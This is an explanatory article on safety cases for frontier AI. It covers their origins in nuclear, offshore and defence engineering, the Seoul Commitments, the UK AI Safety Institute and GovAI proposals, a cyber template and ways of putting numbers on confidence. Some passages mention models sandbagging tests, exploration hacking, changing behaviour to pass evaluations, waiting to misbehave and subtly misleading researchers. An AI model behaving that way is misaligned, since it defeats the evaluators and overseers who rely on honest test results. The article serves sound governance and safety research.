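# Safety cases in frontier AI governance: the UK AI Safety Institute, GovAI and company commitments

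## What safety cases are and how they reached AI policy by May 2024

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. More recently, researchers, governments and companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones). The developer of such a system would have to explain in writing why it is safe enough to train or release, and other people could check the explanation for flaws.

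Writers on AI usually take their definition of a safety case from British defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), part of Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in a given application and environment. The argument matters most, because test results are not a safety case until somebody explains why, taken together, they show that the system is safe. The claim is limited to the stated application and environment, so a case for a vehicle on a test range does not cover the same vehicle on a public road. The ministry considers a system safe if the risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the trouble and cost of controlling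 it. Contractors must draw on diverse evidence, so that one bad test does not undermine the whole argument, and their engineering work must be capable of finding evidence that could refute a safety claim.

The usual alternative to a safety case is a checklist, which is still used for aircraft software. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives the example of DO-178C, an aviation standard with 71 objectives for the most critical software, one of which is that every high-level requirement be accurate, unambiguous and detailed enough. A developer who meets all 71 has complied, but the standard doesn't document why meeting them should make a flight safe. A NASA report, *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases, a general term that covers security and other properties as well as safety.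 The checklist still has a good record. Rushby knew of no aircraft incident caused by badly implemented software, though several had come from faulty requirements, where the code correctly followed a wrong specification.

### Why other industries adopted the method

The practice began in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces it to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. In petrochemicals and transport, companies used to show that something was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about this approach, because the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

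The Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, on a North Sea oil platform, was the turning point for the British offshore industry. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended combining fixed rules with broader goals and requiring a safety case from each operator. Wilkinson explains in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that rules alone would not have worked, because rule-makers could not have kept up with the technology and the installations differed too much in design and ownership for one rulebook. Wilkinson, who regulated the North Sea industry for the British government from 1991 to 2001, contrasts this with American nuclear submarines, where detailed rules are possible because one organisation runs a small number of classes. Frontier AI looks more like the North Sea in both its pace of change and its variety, which partly explains the appeal of safety cases there.

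The rail standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 both require a safety case, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015). In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before approval.

Someone other than the company that writes a safety case decides whether it is good enough. In British defence, a contractor writes the case, but only an "accountable person" with authority to take safety decisions for the ministry can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The ministry can also appoint an independent auditor, and the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access. Offshore, the regulator challenges the operator's argument. A case is also developed in stages rather than written once, just before launch. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for work to start at the concept stage,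 while the design can still change, and for new reports before user trials, production and entry into service.

### The dispute over their value

A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the review's phrase "culture of paper safety" to describe organisations whose staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

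The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her main objection, made in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere, is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Hobbs, writing about railway and car systems, reports that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult to produce and may be impossible. Leveson also made a weaker claim, that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson, who had helped develop the British offshore regime and so was not neutral, replied that Leveson gave no source for this and that published North Sea figures did not support it. But those figures start only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules came in, so they cannot be used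 to compare accident rates before and after the rules. Wilkinson largely agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias, and argued that the remedy is a competent regulator whose job is to attack the case.

The limited evidence in favour of safety cases comes mostly from asking people. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefit justified the cost. A 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues found practitioners mostly positive, but Habli and colleagues point out that it relies entirely on published literature and on what interviewees reported about their own work. *How Do Practitioners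 Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the method.

Habli and colleagues call the evidence base for safety cases "poor", although they work at the University of York, where much of the theory was developed. They do not conclude that the method fails. Evidence is hard to gather because major accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their cases, and nobody will pay to assure the same system twice to compare methods. Most other safety practices are in the same position. They argue that a safety case always takes money and attention that could have gone into other safety work, so it needs to be compared with the alternatives. No one has yet established whether, or where, it does better. The experience of Nimrod and the North Sea does suggest that a case is worth very little without a capable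 and sceptical reader.

### Four kinds of argument for AI

People had been asking AI developers for evidence of safety before anyone spelled out what it should look like. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to draw on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability, and a California bill of 2024 spoke of a "positive safety determination". Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, found such demands too vague, and in March 2024 set out what a developer could actually argue. Their safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some acceptable level, for which they offer 0.1% as an example. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

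- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures that its developer has put around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends and so will not.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

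Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems grew more powerful. The inability argument is enough for a weak model. Once a model has dangerous abilities, that argument no longer holds, and the developer must rely on safeguards, then on the model's own conduct, and eventually perhaps on the judgment of other AI systems.

Even the inability argument, which sounds the simplest, takes several steps. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do in order to carry out those attacks. The developer trains the system on these tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and the system must still fail. The developer must then argue that this training would have revealed the ability if it existed, that the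 system will not acquire it while in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real users will be. The last claim is the hardest to defend and is partly a guess, because users can connect a released model to other software in ways that no red team thought of.

Trustworthiness arguments are less developed. A model may meet situations in use that its testers never tried, or wait for a good opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues thought that dealing with this would probably take fundamental research. They rated sixteen example arguments of all kinds on practicality, the most confidence each could give, and whether it would hold for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. To counter confirmation bias, they also proposed that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

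Buhl and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Bengio and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues as examples of growing academic interest in safety cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, found early versions of the idea in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The Seoul Commitments

Sixteen organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted. This was the first international agreement in which AI companies promised to set limits on risk. Nine of the signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More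 joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions in February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. The table condenses the wording of the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company undertakes to do |
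|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; take account of how well safeguards work |
| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain the choice, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds |
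| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
| 3. Be transparent | VII | Report publicly on how it is doing so, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit; share fuller detail with trusted bodies such as its home government |
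| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to it |

In Paragraph IV, the strongest promise, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may base them on a model's abilities, estimated risks, safeguards or deployment setting. A company may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

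Each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss at the same summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promises but said regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, expected the companies' promises to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

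The term "safety case" does not appear in the commitments. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. When a new model is ready, somebody has to decide whether it could give that help, and the evidence will be indirect. If the model fails a set of tests, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, how closely the tests resemble the real task and what users might add later. Clymer and colleagues had laid out these same steps for the inability argument. A note to the commitments states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not give a method.

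A safety case is one way to supply that reasoning. Buhl and colleagues point out that it would have to do more than confirm that the company had followed its framework, because the threshold itself might be set at the wrong level. The developer would also need to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release. The companies did not commit at Seoul to write such an argument down or to convince anyone else of it. A British defence contractor must satisfy an accountable person at the ministry, and an offshore operator must satisfy a regulator, but under paragraph IV each AI company assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is below a threshold it chose.

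## The 2024 proposals of the UK AI Safety Institute and GovAI

On 23 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, AISI published a plan for research on safety cases. It was written by Geoffrey Irving, who had spent eight years in industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that when he arrived in April, the institute mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and checked how well safeguards worked. The plan was meant to prepare for models that could no longer be shown safe by such tests.

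In 2024, tests of ability were enough to rule out some severe risks, since a model cannot escape human control if it lacks the skills to do so. According to the TIME article *Geoffrey Irving*, tests by AISI and others had found only limited risk in the most advanced models. Like Clymer and colleagues, Irving expected that developers would need other arguments if models became much more capable. Because developers work in different ways, he wanted each to write a safety case suited to its own system.

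Irving did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for a model well beyond those of 2024. Cases for weaker models would be of limited help because many details would differ. AISI therefore planned to write sketches, which are partial cases that spell out how one safety method might work and what evidence would support it, using guesses where necessary. For example, a sketch about a red team attacking a model's safeguards would have to state what the safeguards are, where the model runs and whether the attackers may try again after each failure. This detail lets readers look for flaws in the argument and see which experiments are missing. Irving also wanted templates, which are reusable outlines, because they apply to more systems than sketches full of guessed details.

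Irving expected the work to be hard. Every known approach to very capable systems depended on unsolved scientific or engineering problems, so a sketch would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run. A case would also need negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break the safeguards, which means little without an argument that the team was skilled and had good reason to try. Experts also disagreed widely about whether capable models would try to undermine safety measures, whether people could supervise systems more able than themselves, whether mathematical proofs of safety were practical, and whether progress might level off before severe risks appeared. He saw this disagreement as a reason to start early, since a published sketch gives people something specific to dispute.

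The research problems were still open two years later. In August 2026, Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had co-founded a research organisation called Resolution. In the interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he said he expected AI far beyond human ability within two to three years. He saw no compelling evidence that companies' plans for keeping such systems safe would work past the human level.

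AISI intended to be a hub for this research by writing its own sketches, bringing researchers together and looking for weaknesses in others' sketches. It named three partners: Apollo Research for tests that examine a model's inner workings, Redwood Research for ways to control models that nobody can fully trust, and GovAI for the kinds of evidence a safety case could use. It was also working with two AI companies and another organisation, which it did not name.

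### GovAI's process for writing and reviewing a case

GovAI published its proposal in October 2024. In it, Buhl and colleagues asked how a company or a regulator would use a safety case, whereas Irving had asked what research would make safety cases possible. In the process they describe, the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. Inside a company, one team could write the case and another could approve it before senior managers decide on a release. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision. Reviewers and decision-makers assume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

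As in British defence, work on the safety case should start early, because a draft written before training helps engineers see which safeguards the model will need and which records to keep. After release, the developer checks whether the claims still hold. If the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share. It should also revise the case when users find a new way around the safeguards.

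Safety engineers consider this continuity essential. Feakins and colleagues argue that the use of safety cases in other industries is only a reason to adopt them for AI if AI developers also adopt the methods those industries apply throughout a system's life. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss these methods.

### A sample case

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a case for an imaginary model. It has four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

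The scope defines which system the case covers and under what conditions. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and its main training took 10²⁶ calculations. Anyone with a free online account can use it, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and added software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the company must write a new case. A wide scope makes the argument harder to make, because nobody can examine every use of a general-purpose system. Cases for more capable models may have to cover only particular applications.

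The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In the sample, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This number is only an example, and experts have not agreed on a threshold. The 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues offered would be ten thousand times higher if applied to a one-year period. Thresholds from other industries give limited guidance because they cover different harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. For each British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

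The sample uses an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues break it down into "red lines", dangerous abilities that the model must not have, and claim that it has crossed none of them. The evidence consists of:

- a report on how the company identified the risks
- a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines
- the results of the ability tests, with the code that produced them
- a report by outside red-teamers
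- a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough even for near-term systems.

### Why early cases rely on proxies

None of this evidence measures the probability in the objective. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why a company could not measure it by watching the model in use. Suppose the probability of a disaster is p in every year. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that fits such a record at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

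(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. Bringing the upper bound down to 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million years without a disaster. After ten such years, the bound is still about 26%. Running many copies of the model does not reduce the time needed, because the limit applies to everything the model does in a year for all its users together.

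Engineers have met this problem before. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers could expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* states that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which follows from the same 3/n rule. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

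A developer therefore needs something it can measure before release. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use broad, qualitative objectives, or proxies such as capability thresholds, and to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. Koessler and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the Buhl paper, explain how to connect a proxy to a risk. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, for instance how good laboratory advice could help a terrorist group build a weapon, and estimates how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to base decisions mainly on such thresholds, because direct estimates of risk are still too unreliable. Capability thresholds were the most common approach in companies'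 frameworks by 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Using a proxy moves most of the uncertainty into the step from ability to harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly found that combining different kinds of evidence about critical software lets engineers demonstrate more reliability than testing alone, but not the very high levels that some applications require. In the sample case, the experts who set the red lines are in effect vouching that a model below those lines has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people. Nothing on the list of evidence could support a claim that precise. Until risk estimates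 improve, a qualitative objective would more accurately describe what such a case can show.

### Use within companies

Four companies had published safety frameworks when Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper. By February 2025 there were more than 11, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl wrote for AISI with Irving and others. (The two proposals thus come from a small circle of people, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

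A safety case could support a company's safety framework in three ways. It could record how the company applied the framework to a particular model. It could also let the company commit to a result in the framework, such as sufficient safeguards, even though nobody yet knows which safeguards to specify. And it would push the company to justify the framework's thresholds.

Companies could write safety cases without any law requiring it. Managers would use the case to decide whether to train or release a model, engineers would use it to keep track of risks as the model changed, and customers and governments could read it for reassurance. If a safeguard stopped working, staff could see which conclusions had depended on it. Writing a safety case costs money, and a company with poor risk management would also have to improve it. Buhl and colleagues expect that extra cost to be small for companies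 that already keep the commitments they made in Seoul.

### Safety cases or specific rules

A government could start by requiring companies to submit safety cases without gaining the power to block a release. Its staff would learn how the leading developers work, which would help them write rules for less advanced systems. Under a stronger law, a regulator would use the case to judge whether a company had met a duty to manage risk. The regulator could require its approval of the case before a release, as nuclear regulators do before they license a plant, or consult the case after an accident to decide whether the company had been negligent.

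The alternative is a set of rules that name the tests and safeguards a developer must use. The table condenses Buhl and colleagues' comparison.

| Issue | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Hard to write for a new technology and slow to update; no reward for doing better | Developers choose methods that suit the system |
| Who must find adequate measures | The regulator, who usually knows less | The developer, who usually knows more |
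| Transparency | Usually public, clear and fairly short | Often long and technical, and perhaps not fully public |
| Consistency | Much the same test for every company | Depends on the regulator's judgment |
| Gaming | Companies can exploit loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review |
| Regulatory capture (undue industry influence) | Lobbyists can target the rule-making | More room for favours, and more reliance on industry for knowledge |
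| Cost to developers | Often lower, unless the rules demand wasteful work | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to the regulator | High when writing and updating rules, low when checking | Perhaps low at the start, high for each review |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases. As in the North Sea, rules might not keep up with the technology, and experts have little confidence in any particular list of measures. Developers are few, know more than regulators do, and can afford the expense. Buhl and colleagues are less certain that the risk is high enough to justify the expense, since experts disagree, but they think it is difficult to rule out high risks from future systems.

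Their argument against fixed rules is convincing for the newest models. The argument from expertise is weaker, because a regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also know too little to spot a bad safety case, and would have no clear rule to apply instead. They leave open whether gaming and capture would be worse under rules or under safety cases.

The United States faced a similar choice after the 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission on the disaster recommended an approach like the North Sea's, as Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"*. The Center for Progressive Reform objected in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*, describing safety cases as secret plans and warning that the government would need time to build its capacity to regulate. The Center preferred to make companies install the best available fail-safe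 equipment. The United States did have less capacity, with one inspector for every 56 offshore installations compared with about one for every three in Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010).

With so few developers, an AI regulator could match the British ratio with a small staff. Finding people who can judge the work is harder, and Buhl and colleagues accept that governments may have to pay more than usual. Their conclusion therefore depends on having a regulator with that expertise. Without one, a few public rules that outsiders can check may protect people better than a confidential argument that no capable critic has examined. Buhl and colleagues favour some mixture of rules and safety cases. A regulator could set rules for well-understood risks and, as the frontier moves on, turn the best practices from earlier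 safety cases into rules for systems of similar ability.

### Reservations and recommendations

Buhl and colleagues warned that safety cases may be inadvisable unless the methods and the reviewers improve. They thought that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments in 2024, although experts disagreed about how far to trust the tests. More dangerous models would require the other kinds of argument, which had no well-established methods. A capable model might change its behaviour to pass a test, so developers might need evidence about how the model works internally, which they did not have.

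Good reviewers need expertise, time, access to the model and the power to demand information. Companies will find it hard to get all of this from independent reviewers. Their own safety staff know the models best but are the least independent, while members of an ethics board may have less time and less practical experience. Outside organisations could repeat some of the tests, review the whole case or write an opposing risk case. Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies should only advise at first, and make decisions once they have some practice.

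The 2024 proposals recommend that developers write safety cases for their next generation of models rather than wait, because people will learn to write and review cases by doing it. Developers should also share these cases with governments, consider publishing edited versions, and commit to releasing later generations only after a case has passed internal review. The proposals call on governments to seek voluntary agreements, set up a secure way to receive cases, support research and independent reviewers, and consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with the law. AISI provided one form of support in November 2024 by publishing a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It called the template a proof of concept.

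The recommended commitment seems to conflict with their advice that decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. The two are compatible if a company must hold a model back when it cannot make a convincing safety case, and still needs other grounds for releasing the model when it can. Even so, the internal reviewers would work for the company that wants to release the model.

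## Method and criticism, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 proposals urged companies to write safety cases, although nobody yet knew how to write a complete one. In February 2025, AISI published *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, 2025), which argues that a safety case can help a developer show decision-makers that a system is safe and fulfil many of the Seoul Commitments.

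The word "scalable" echoes the GovAI paper, in which Buhl and colleagues described safety cases as a tool that developers could use immediately and later extend to much more capable systems. On this reading, the format stays the same while the arguments change. AISI did not yet have those arguments, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in an article AISI published on 10 February, four days before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

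### From writer to decision-maker

The article keeps the stages of GovAI's process but replaces the reviewer with a red team, whose explicit job is to attack the case. Either the red team or the decision-maker can send the case back to the writer with comments.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give three examples of how developers might use safety cases. A developer might write a case to check that a forthcoming system meets the company's safety framework, and have an outside organisation red-team it. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank might consult a case that is still in progress. A response team might check whether the case written for a model's release already covers a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that has been posted on social media. The last two uses only work if the case is kept up to date and staff can find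 the relevant part quickly, which is difficult with a long technical document.

They expected safety cases to be most useful inside companies at first, with some sharing or publication later. They also left open several questions of method:

- how to word the claim at the top of a case
- which notation suits frontier AI
- how to put a number on confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and test results generalise.

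Other questions are whether testers may miss some of what a model can do, and whether a future model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. According to Feakins and colleagues, another question in the paper is how far current training methods encourage deceptive behaviour.

### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is a cyber template that AISI published with GovAI in November 2024. Its main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this claim down in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which arguments explain why a piece of evidence supports a claim, or why several small claims add up to a larger one. It also records defeaters, which are considerations that would undo a claim if they were true.

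The template separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from novel ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to look for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

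To support the claim, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. The pass mark is based on how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises. The testers must also try hard to bring out hidden abilities, as in Clymer and colleagues' version of the inability argument. The developer needs to test only the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

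Most of these steps have a defeater. Testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on, and a hostile government might have private data that would let it train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks on the choice of exercises, and cautious thresholds to allow for what the testers miss.

Novel attacks need a different approach, since nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer promises to monitor for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This part of the case accepts that the model may be able to do harm and relies on the developer to react, so it is no longer an inability argument. It also helps little with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Goemans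 and colleagues note two further defeaters: the harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

### The billion-dollar step

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded the part on novel attacks, using invented details, to see how much confidence it could support. In their version, the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It then has to show that an attack could not do too much damage in that time. The argument takes one step:

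1. No past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection.
2. Therefore no novel attack that uses AI will cause harm above $1 billion over seven days.

Barrett and colleagues call this a substitution, because it replaces the claim the company needs with a similar one it can check against records. The step is valid only if past attacks are a good guide to attacks that use AI. They write this assumption into the case but leave its justification to an outside "theory", which subject experts would have to supply. That will be hard, since this part of the case exists only because the new attacks may not resemble the old ones. The historical claim also differs slightly from the original because it starts counting at detection, so it leaves out any losses that built up before anybody noticed the attack.

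Barrett and colleagues point out another defeater of their own argument, which is that it considers only monetary harm. An attack that disabled hospital equipment could kill many people and cost far less than $1 billion. The historical claim could then be true without showing that the risk is acceptable. They suggest elsewhere in the paper that a definition of unacceptable risk could cover lives as well as money, in which case the company would also need evidence about deaths.

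### How sure is sure enough?

A decision-maker who reads "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" cannot tell how confident to be in that claim. Goemans and colleagues listed this as a weakness of their template and proposed giving each claim a probability. Barrett and colleagues later used made-up figures to try this on the claim that a company can take its model offline within seven days.

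| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the assumption behind it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within one day of the case failing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh figure, 0.8, is for the assumption that no time is lost between the three stages. If all seven are independent, the chance that they all hold is

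0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method treats the amount by which each figure falls short of 1 as doubt, and subtracts the total doubt from 1. Here the total is 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as no confidence.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. With seven equally certain parts, each needs about 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. The cautious method gives nearly the same answer. By the same arithmetic, a case with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that executives would take a profitable product offline within a day.

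These low results are estimates of the chance that every step of the argument holds. A model can be safe even if one step fails, so a low result does not mean that the model is probably dangerous. The method also penalises thoroughness, since every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that arguments with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better.

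Getting credible figures is a separate problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, play experts from different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel estimated a 71% chance that harm would outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, which makes the procedure reproducible. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

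Safety practitioners are mostly sceptical of such numbers. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the figures are useful for comparing arguments and deciding what to work on, but are not reliable as absolute measures of confidence. In their example, refuting the doubt about slow detection raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown raises it only to 0.20. The company would therefore gain more by working on detection.

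They recommend giving decision-makers a visual summary alongside any numerical estimate, showing the quality of the evidence and the argument and how much experts agree. They also suggest stating the probability in the claim itself, as GovAI's sample case does, so that the writer has to argue for that figure directly. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

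### A way to divide up research

AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended, also used safety cases to plan research. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained that the team starts with a safety case it would like to be able to write and works out what would have to be true for the case to succeed. Each missing piece becomes a research problem, and different groups can work on these problems at the same time.

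Pfau's example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The method is meant for tasks where people have no correct answers to train the model on. The top claim is that a model trained this way is safe to use on a certain range of problems, which requires at least three things:

- Honesty has to be the winning strategy. This is a question for theory, and the team hoped for a proof that once neither debater can do better by changing its approach, both are being honest.
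- Training has to have reached that point. A model might avoid trying out behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking, and its scores could still look as if training had finished.
- The model must not mislead its users over time. Each answer might look reasonable while the answers together steer researchers away from a promising direction.

The team wanted to fund several attempts at each problem, and expected other training methods to raise much the same problems. It published its work on the example in May 2025 as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

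### A departure from safety engineering

Meanwhile, safety engineers had started to object to what AI researchers were calling safety cases. In a March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues complain that most of this literature is about the decision to release a finished model. Developers test the model, find nothing bad enough to stop the release, and use those results to argue that it is safe. Aircraft makers also test their products, but the tests are only one part of their argument, because an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development.

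They also object that the cyber template gives evidence for its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. They criticise Clymer and colleagues' proposal that reviewers read an opposing "risk case", because the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for weaker systems, when such arguments may matter more as systems become more capable.

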